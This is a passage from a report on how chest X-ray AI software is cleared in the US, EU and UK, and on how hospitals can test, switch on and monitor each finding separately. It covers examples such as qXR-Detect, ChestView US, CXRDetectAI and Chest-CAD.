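| qXR-Detect | Hardware | Not given | 0.958 (0.950–0.966) | Not given | Not given |
| qXR-Detect | Pleura | Not given | 0.950 (0.940–0.960) | Not given | Not given |
| qXR-Detect | Other | Not given | 0.915 (0.895–0.935) | Not given | Not given |
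| qXR-Detect | Lung | Not given | 0.893 (0.879–0.907) | Not given | Not given |
| qXR-Detect | Mediastinum or hila | Not given | 0.891 (0.875–0.907) | Not given | Not given |
| qXR-Detect | Bone | Not given | 0.879 (0.854–0.905) | Not given | Not given |

Only the CXRDetectAI summary lets a reader check how many pneumothoraces the program detected. The FDA may have seen more detailed results for the other two programs, since a summary covers only part of a submission, but hospitals can't see those results.

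ChestView US combines effusion and pneumothorax into one group. Its test covered 3,884 cases, and the width of the confidence intervals suggests that roughly 850 of them had a pleural abnormality. If 85 of those were pneumothoraces, the program could have missed half of them and still reached 89.2% sensitivity for the group by detecting 94% of the effusions. The summary contains no evidence that it did so badly, though it doesn't rule that out.

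The ChestView figures in the table are for the lower of two thresholds. The program draws a dotted box around a region that scores above the lower threshold and a solid box around one that scores above the higher one. At the higher threshold, sensitivity hardly changes for pleural abnormalities (87.0%) but falls to 48.2% for nodules. A doctor who looked only at solid boxes would miss about half of the nodules.

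Companies that use the triage route usually disclose more. According to Innolitics, Qure.ai reported 344 effusions among 1,070 scans for its triage product, but the company's summary for qXR-Detect doesn't state how many images were in the standalone test. Annalise tested its pneumothorax triage software on 413 positive and 536 negative cases (Innolitics). RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists 139 positives and 480 negatives for Aidoc's BriefCase.

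### Clearance on pooled results

The FDA has cleared at least one product, Chest-CAD, whose main clinical test used a single pooled score. The program assigns each suspicious region to one of eight categories. In its reader study, 24 doctors read 238 cases with and without the program. The primary measure, one AUC aggregated across the categories, rose from 0.836 to 0.894 with the program.

That study included very few positives for some categories. Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues describe the same program in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* and count 34 positive labels for soft tissue. Each case had three labels per category, so this amounts to about 11 cases. The bone category, which covers everything from rib fractures to tumours, had 103 positive labels, or about 34 cases.

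Chest-CAD's standalone test was much larger, with 20,000 cases, and its summary gives AUC, sensitivity and specificity for each category. Sensitivity ranges from 85.4% for bones to 96.7% for hardware. But the headline AUC of 0.976 is higher than the mean of the eight category AUCs, 0.960, and higher than six of the eight individually. A micro average, which pools all the categories into one list, could produce this gap.

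Innolitics' *DeepTek CXR Analyzer v1.0* also lists an aggregate sensitivity of 92.6% and an aggregate AUC of 0.974 across lungs, pleura, heart and hardware.

The reader study for qXR-Detect shows that a program's standalone AUC, even for a single category, is a poor guide to how much it will help doctors with that category. Eighteen doctors read 301 images, and the main score rewarded marking an abnormality in the right place and penalized false marks. With the program's help, the overall score rose from 0.689 to 0.751. It rose by 0.102 for bone, the category with the program's lowest AUC, but by only 0.010 for hardware, the category with its highest. The program was worse at locating hardware than anything else, which may partly explain the small gain.

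In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) says it detects the same four groups of findings as ChestView US, with pneumothorax again under pleural space abnormalities. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance without accuracy figures. Broad training may well help with rare findings, but a hospital would need DeepHealth's test results to know whether it did.

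### A clearance with a pass mark for each finding

NEUROCAREAI set the same criteria for effusion and pneumothorax before testing CXRDetectAI. For each finding, the AUC had to exceed 0.95, and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 80%. Three radiologists provided the reference standard for 839 X-rays.

The summary also divides the results by pneumothorax size, equipment, age, sex, race and the presence of medical devices. The program detected 21 of 23 small pneumothoraces, or 91%, with an interval of 72% to 99%. The lower end of that interval wouldn't have met the 80% criterion, but the criterion applied only to the full set of 190 pneumothoraces, 167 of which were large.

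The device results again raise the possibility that a program detects chest drains rather than air. The published percentages imply that 134 of the 221 images with medical devices showed a pneumothorax, compared with 56 of the 618 without. The summary gives no sensitivity for pneumothorax without a device, but subtraction suggests the program detected 53 of the 56, or about 95%. This is reassuring, although the devices included more than chest drains, and with only 56 cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 85%.

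False alarms were a bigger problem. The program wrongly flagged about one in four images that showed a device but no effusion. NEUROCAREAI argues that this matters less because a specialist reads every image. That is fair for triage, where a false alarm mainly puts the queue in the wrong order, but an intensive care unit, where most patients have tubes or wires, would see many of these alarms.

Pneumothorax appeared in 23% of the test images. At a prevalence of 0.5%, only about 13% of the pneumothorax alerts would be correct.

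### Updating a cleared program

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a predetermined change control plan lets it make planned changes without one. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve, and the FDA reviews it along with the product. Such plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to them in 12 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026.

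Qure.ai has a plan for qXR-Detect that allows two changes:

- Retraining the existing network on new X-rays of adults, to improve performance.
- Replacing the part of the network that extracts visual features, currently a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole image.

The second change is substantial, and the plan lists "new failure modes" among its risks. Before releasing either update, Qure.ai must compare it with the original and show an improvement "without introducing any regression across the six existing condition categories". The updated version can't add outputs or uses, and Qure.ai must describe the changes to users in revised labelling and release notes.

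The limits therefore apply to whole categories rather than individual findings. Suppose that effusions outnumber pneumothoraces by nine to one in the pleura category. An update could lower sensitivity for pneumothorax from 80% to 60% and raise it for effusion from 90% to 93%, and sensitivity for the category would still rise from 89.0% to 89.7%. The plan includes subgroup analysis, which might reveal the loss, but the summary doesn't list the subgroups. The summary also mentions a non-inferiority test without giving the margin.

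The law on these plans doesn't require a limit for each finding, but the FDA could ask for one. Such limits would be easy to write for a product like CXRDetectAI, which has named findings and a separate pass mark for each.

### The European Union

In the EU, a company needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) has to check the company's evidence.

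Article 61 of the regulation requires enough clinical evidence to support the intended purpose. The company specifies and justifies how much is enough, and the notified body assesses that justification. If the intended purpose names pneumothorax, the notified body can ask for evidence on pneumothorax. But the regulation sets no minimum number of cases, so two notified bodies might accept different amounts. After the product goes on sale, the company has to keep collecting clinical data, which could in principle fill gaps on rare findings.

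Hospitals see less of this evidence than they would in the United States. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest-risk group. For a class IIa or IIb chest X-ray program, a hospital must rely on the instructions for use, published studies and whatever the company agrees to share. According to Imaging Technology News, European customers already use a CE-marked program built on the same model as DeepHealth's Chest XRay for more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

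The EU's AI Act adds further duties, because it classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body. Three of them are relevant here:

- Test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
- The instructions for use must state the program's accuracy and the measures used, and where appropriate its performance for specific groups of people.
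- A change that the company planned in advance, and that the original assessment covered, doesn't count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment. This resembles the American change control plan.

None of these explicitly requires a company to report accuracy for each finding. A company could probably comply by reporting one mean AUC, unless the notified body or a future technical standard required more.

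These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

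### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates which devices companies can sell, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which ones to use.

The MHRA's position on updates is close to the FDA's. In October 2023, the two agencies and Health Canada published joint principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and maintained over the product's life. They are too general to settle whether a limit should apply to each finding.

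NICE addressed a narrower question in *Artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer in primary care referrals* (2023), which assessed 14 products for patients whose family doctors had sent them for an X-ray. NICE concluded that more research was needed before it could recommend any of them for this purpose. Hospitals already using the software could continue, but only as part of an evaluation and with a clinician reviewing each image.

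NICE starts from a disease and a group of patients rather than a product's list of findings. Good results on pneumothorax or effusion, or a high mean AUC, would not help a company here. The drawback is that each assessment covers only one use, so a program with 40 findings could need many assessments.

### How much evidence should a rare finding need?

The lists of findings are getting longer. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a tool in development that would draft reports covering more than 100 findings. The FDA has given it a breakthrough designation, which speeds up contact with the agency but does not allow the company to sell the tool. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same designation for another program that drafts reports.

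NEUROCAREAI's criterion gives an idea of how many X-rays it would take to collect full evidence on every finding. For the lower end of the interval to exceed 80%, a test of a program that detected 90% of cases would need about 70 positives, and a test of one that missed nothing would still need 17. If a finding appears on one X-ray in 5,000, collecting 70 positives takes about 350,000 consecutive X-rays. Searching old reports for likely cases takes much less work, but it tends to miss the cases that radiologists overlooked, where software could help most.

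A strict rule could therefore lead companies to drop rare findings from their products, leaving doctors with no help on conditions they seldom see. Small companies would find it hardest to collect the cases. The risk from a weak detector is also limited if a radiologist reads every image and the program only adds marks.

Grouping findings also has a better justification than convenience. A program that labels a region "pleura" makes a weaker claim than one that labels it "pneumothorax". The "pleura" label directs the doctor to the region, and a test of the whole category measures how often a closer look is justified. No company could collect enough examples of every rare bone tumour, but a program that marks anything abnormal in a bone might still find some of them.

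This argument holds only when the program marks something. When ChestView US finds nothing, it prints "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest) and lists the four groups it covers. A busy emergency doctor may take that as evidence against a pneumothorax, although the published test doesn't show how often the program misses one. Review by a doctor is also weaker protection than it sounds, since the young radiologists in Rome accepted some of the program's errors without checking them.

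Several positions lie between full evidence and a pooled score:

| Approach | Who uses or proposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a short list of named findings, each with its own pass mark | NEUROCAREAI, through the FDA's triage route | Slow for products with many findings |
| Clear broad categories, then study specific abnormalities within them | Anderson and colleagues | The product is already on sale while the evidence is missing |
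| Allow use within an evaluation while research continues | NICE | Rare findings may still be too few to assess |
| Require developers to disclose performance for relevant groups | The AI Act, for groups of people | Doesn't cover findings explicitly |

Anderson and colleagues tested Chest-CAD on specific abnormalities in a subset of cases, but they say the less common ones need a larger sample. Companies can also seek clearance for rare findings a few at a time. Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, reports on software aimed at only two findings, pneumomediastinum and lung collapse.

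The best rule probably depends on how dangerous and how rare the finding is. Pneumothorax should have its own pass mark because it can kill quickly. The cost of collecting cases doesn't justify an exemption, since NEUROCAREAI, Annalise and Aidoc each collected between 139 and 413. Requiring a separate pass mark for every rare bone abnormality would keep out useful software for little gain in safety, so one result for the whole category is reasonable, provided the product doesn't claim to identify each abnormality.

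Publishing the number of positive cases and the number detected for each finding would cost much less than collecting new cases, and hospitals would at least know which findings were almost untested.

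## What a hospital should require before switching a finding on

After a product is cleared, the hospital still has to decide which of its findings doctors will see. A radiology department can do this in seven steps:

1. Rank the findings by the harm of a missed case and of a false alert.
2. Ask the maker for test results on each finding.
3. Set a minimum for each finding before seeing any local results.
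4. Run the program silently on local X-rays.
5. Decide on each finding separately.
6. Switch the findings on one at a time.
7. Monitor each finding, and repeat the test after every update.

### Ranking the findings

Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester had to choose which of the 124 findings in Annalise's program should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. Clinicians and the supplier first sorted the findings into critical, high and standard groups (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). Critical findings always get priority, high ones may get it, and standard ones don't.

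The team then compared how often the program flagged each finding in patients with lung cancer and in ordinary referrals. This comparison can't replace clinical judgment. Spinal arthritis, for example, was more common in the cancer group, probably because those patients were 12 years older on average.

A ranking should consider both kinds of error:

| Finding | Harm of a missed case | Harm of a false alert | What to require |
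|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Can kill within hours | A second look, or at worst an unnecessary chest drain | High sensitivity, including for small cases without a drain |
| Nodule | Can delay a cancer diagnosis by months | A CT scan and weeks of worry | Good sensitivity and a limit on false alerts |
| Pleural effusion | Usually delays treatment | An ultrasound scan | Good sensitivity for large effusions |
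| Fracture | Ranges from none to serious breathing problems | Extra imaging | Separate results for new and old fractures |
| Atelectasis | Often small | Distraction from other alerts | Few false alerts |

### Asking the maker for results

For every finding that the hospital might switch on, the maker should supply:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Numbers of positive images, negative images and patients | A sensitivity of 100% may come from two cases |
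| Reference standard, including the treatment of uncertain cases | Leaving out difficult images raises the score |
| Software version and threshold | The results apply only to that combination |
| Cases detected and false alerts, with 95% intervals | The hospital can recalculate precision for its own prevalence |
| Results for important subtypes | A good overall score can hide missed small or untreated cases |

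Professional bodies differ on whether makers should report results for each finding. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, comes closest to requiring it. It would require AI platforms to list the abnormalities they looked for, with the sensitivity and specificity for each. It doesn't require case counts or confidence intervals.

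In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) also want results for each finding, but from the hospital's own tests. They propose a local profile of each program, broken down by disease label, scanner, imaging protocol and patient group. Their opinion article doesn't test whether such profiles improve care.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College's council approved in 2026, is less specific. It encourages makers to publish results for relevant patient groups and to report how those results change with each version, but it doesn't mention separate results for each finding. A formal accreditation programme could cover this, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI* reports that council approval for one is expected in spring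 2027.

Research standards have a similar gap. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum criteria for reporting such studies. Its checklist includes the threshold, the reference standard, the intended sample size, a table of results against the reference standard, and confidence intervals. All of these would be useful for each finding, but a study of a 14-finding program could satisfy the checklist with one pooled table.

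A model card, a short standard description of a model, may not help either. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls for cards that summarise the training data and limitations. The card by Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, lists four labels, a rule for setting thresholds and several limitations, but gives no accuracy figures for any label.

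### Setting minimums and running the silent test

The American College of Radiology recommends agreeing on acceptable performance before a local test begins. For each finding, the department should write down:

- the smallest number of positive cases it will accept as a test
- the lowest acceptable sensitivity, which the lower end of the confidence interval must exceed
- the largest acceptable number of false alerts per 100 X-rays
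- the non-inferiority margin, if the program would replace an installed one

In the silent test, often called shadow mode, the program analyses new X-rays but nobody treating the patients sees its output, so it can't influence the radiologists' reports.

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes such an audit for pneumothorax. Software searches the reports for pneumothorax and matches them with the program's alerts, and a radiologist reviews the disagreements. Besides the usual measures, the department calculates an enhanced detection rate:

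enhanced detection rate = (confirmed cases that the program flagged and the report missed) / (all confirmed cases)

Suppose the reports identify 95 pneumothoraces and the program finds five more, so that 5% of the known cases were found only by the program. If the program also raised 400 false alerts, radiologists would check 80 false alerts for each extra case. The audit doesn't count pneumothoraces that both the report and the program missed, so it will overestimate sensitivity. Reviewing patients who had a CT within a few hours of the X-ray can uncover some of these missed cases.

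The College also offers a simpler audit that reviews only the program's positive results. It measures precision but can't detect misses.

A silent test has to record results for each finding from the start. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested version 3.2 of qXR on 522 X-rays from an English hospital trust. Most of the team worked for qXR's manufacturer. The program flagged 62 of the 64 abnormal images, but the study judged each image only as normal or abnormal. If the program had missed a nodule but flagged an enlarged heart on the same image, the result would still have counted as correct.

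### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital has one program installed and is considering a new one (all numbers here are invented). It has run both on the same 5,000 X-rays, one per patient, including extra cases of pneumothorax and nodules from earlier years. The new program has a higher mean AUC, 0.893 compared with 0.870.

| Finding | Positives | Old AUC | New AUC | Difference (95% interval) | Margin | Decision |
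|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 400 | 0.930 | 0.950 | +0.020 (+0.004 to +0.036) | 0.03 | Adopt |
| Cardiomegaly | 300 | 0.920 | 0.910 | −0.010 (−0.032 to +0.012) | 0.05 | Adopt |
| Consolidation | 250 | 0.850 | 0.880 | +0.030 (+0.001 to +0.059) | 0.04 | Adopt |
| Nodule | 150 | 0.800 | 0.850 | +0.050 (+0.009 to +0.091) | 0.03 | Adopt |
| Pneumothorax | 120 | 0.980 | 0.930 | −0.050 (−0.078 to −0.022) | 0.02 | Keep the old program |
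| Fracture | 20 | 0.840 | 0.870 | +0.030 (−0.07 to +0.13) | 0.05 | Collect more cases |
| Atelectasis | 200 | 0.740 | 0.790 | +0.050 (+0.011 to +0.089) | 0.05 | Leave off |
| Pneumoperitoneum | 3 | 0.900 | 0.960 | +0.060 (too few cases for an interval) | 0.02 | Leave off |

The hospital adopts the new program for the first four findings because each meets its margin and the program also meets the requirements for sensitivity and false alerts. It may be slightly worse at detecting cardiomegaly, but the department had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.05 because an enlarged heart is seldom an emergency.

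For pneumothorax, the entire interval is below −0.02, so the loss exceeds the margin. If the scores follow bell curves, sensitivity at 95% specificity falls from about 90% to 67%. The hospital therefore keeps the old program for pneumothorax and hides the new program's output for that finding. If the supplier can't hide it, or running both programs costs too much, the hospital has to choose one program for all findings, and the pneumothorax loss would be a strong reason to keep the old one.

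The fracture result could be a gain or an unacceptable loss. The hospital needs about 190 fractures to test for a margin of 0.05, by the earlier formula. In the meantime, the old program's fracture alerts stay on because they passed an earlier test on images from several hospitals.

Atelectasis shows why beating the old program isn't enough to justify switching a finding on. To detect 80% of cases, the new program would have to flag about 38% of the X-rays without atelectasis. The old program would flag even more of them, so the department switches the finding off in both.

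Pneumoperitoneum, or free air in the abdomen, accounts for a third of the gain in the mean AUC but appears on only three images. Even if the new program detected all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%. The hospital should keep this finding off while it looks for more cases elsewhere. The search is worth the effort because the condition can be an emergency.

### Switching on and monitoring

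*Does It Work, Help, and Stay? (2025)* recommends a limited trial before full deployment. The same approach works for individual findings. A department might show nodule alerts to a few radiologists for a month, then to everyone, before adding consolidation. If the department switched on four findings at once and reporting slowed down, it would struggle to tell which one was responsible.

The Manchester results show how costly the last few findings can be:

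| Findings that trigger priority | Cancer patients flagged | Ordinary referrals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

With 41 findings switched on instead of 32, the AI flagged 18 more of the 1,282 cancer patients, but it also moved another 16% of ordinary referrals up the queue. If too many X-rays get priority, the urgent ones no longer stand out. The trusts chose the 32-finding list using the same data, so it may do somewhat worse on new patients.

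Once a finding is switched on, the department needs to track it separately. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the program and radiologists disagree on 3% of pneumothorax cases in one audit and 8% in a later one. The College suggests that this could prompt a review of those cases and closer monitoring. With 100 cases in each audit, the rise could be chance, but with 300 it probably isn't. A review takes little enough work to be worthwhile either way.

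In the United States, hospitals can compare their results through Assess-AI, a registry that checks program outputs against radiology reports. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), it covers pneumothorax, pleural effusion, pneumoperitoneum and misplaced tubes, among other uses. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes monthly agreement rates for each use and program alongside the national rate.

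Agreement, like accuracy, can be very high for a rare finding even if the program never flags it, so the department should calculate agreement separately for reports with and without the finding. Agreement may also rise after launch simply because radiologists follow the program. The comparison is fairer if some radiologists read a sample of X-rays before they see the program's output.

Updates to other equipment can matter as much as updates to the program. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a software upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all studies. A new threshold solved the problem. In another case, two versions of a program for measuring lung nodules on CT gave different nodule counts in 80% of scans. For about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change their follow-up.

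A department can prepare for such changes by keeping a fixed set of labelled X-rays and running every new version on it. The maker shouldn't have access to this set, since it could tune the program to those images. If the X-ray equipment changes, the department needs new images, because the old ones can't be used to measure the effect of the change. The department should also decide in advance who can switch a finding off and what result would require it, as the American College of Radiology recommends for whole programs.

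Makers don't always announce their updates clearly. The Royal College of Radiologists says its members are concerned about this and wants makers to tell clinicians about every update. A hospital can require this notice in its contract, along with the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

### When cases, labels or scores are missing

Few hospitals have enough positive cases of their own to measure sensitivity. The Manchester team used 1,282 cancer patients from a regional registry for that, and 13,802 recent referrals to measure how often the program would flag ordinary patients. A department could do the same for pneumothorax, using older or shared positive cases and recent local negative cases.

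The borrowed cases have to resemble those the program will be used on. The registry set included only cancers where the original report had described an abnormality, so it couldn't test whether the program would catch what radiologists miss. A patient also counted as detected if the program flagged any of the chosen findings, even one unrelated to the tumour. Pooling cases can hide local problems, such as the uneven results for consolidation in the study by Basar and colleagues, so hospitals that share cases should list their results separately.

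Labelling is expensive, but most images don't need a new expert reading. Suppose a silent test covers 10,000 X-rays. The program flags pneumothorax on 250, the reports mention it on 80, and 60 are on both lists. A radiologist needs to review the 270 images on either list. Reviewing a random sample of the other 9,730 adds little. If a sample of 300 shows no pneumothorax, there could still be about 97 cases among the rest. It is more efficient to review patients who had a CT soon afterwards and images that scored just below the threshold.

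Awais and Rehman likewise consider it unrealistic to have experts check every case after launch, and suggest sampling disagreements, overrides and known safety incidents. Even sampling takes time many departments don't have. In a census cited by the Royal College of Radiologists, 37% of radiology departments said AI had increased their workload, and 56% reported no effect. The College wants a single national monitoring system to reduce the burden. Until one exists, departments can concentrate their monitoring on the most dangerous findings and leave switched off any they lack the resources to test.

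Some makers provide only yes-or-no results, which are enough to measure sensitivity, specificity and precision, but not to see what another threshold would do. Kumar and colleagues had the scores for overall abnormality, so they could show that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would have caught both missed cases but reduced specificity from 76% to 52%. A maker that won't release scores for routine use may agree to release them for the acceptance test, or to run the same images at several thresholds.

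Access to the scores doesn't entitle a hospital to change the program however it likes. Awais and Rehman note that the hospital may be allowed to change thresholds, depending on the product, but that retraining will almost always require the maker's involvement and a regulatory review.

### What doctors should see

Staff may assume an AI program has checked for something when it hasn't. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical case of a child with bleeding in the brain. The radiographer noticed the abnormality on the CT scan but told nobody, assuming the program would mark the scan as urgent. It wasn't approved for children, and the report came hours late.

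A blank space beside "pneumothorax" is just as ambiguous. The program may have found nothing, the department may have switched the finding off, or the analysis may have failed. Each situation needs its own wording:

| Status | Example on screen |
|---|---|
| Alert | Nodule: possible, right upper lung |
| Tested, no alert | Pneumothorax: no alert (misses about 10 in 100) |
| Unproven, no alert | Pneumoperitoneum: too few test cases, check the image |
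| Off | Atelectasis: not checked by AI |
| Unsuitable image | Pleural effusion: not assessed on this view |
| Failed | No AI result for this X-ray |

The "unproven" status suits a finding whose false alert rate is known but which has too few positive cases to measure sensitivity. Doctors see its alerts, which may point to something real, but the screen never presents the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition. The hospital in the worked example could give pneumoperitoneum this status instead of switching it off, if false alerts were rare.

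The Royal College of Radiologists' draft would require the image viewer to list the abnormalities the program evaluated, with the accuracy for each. Doctors would still have to work out what was missing from the list, so the screen should also name any dangerous finding that is switched off or unproven. A program with 124 findings can't show them all at once, so the rest could go in a list that opens with a click.

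The screen should not show general messages such as "normal" or "no abnormality detected" while detection of any dangerous finding is switched off or unproven. The department can test the wording before launch by showing sample screens to emergency doctors and asking which findings the program has checked. If the doctors name a finding that is switched off, the display needs to change.
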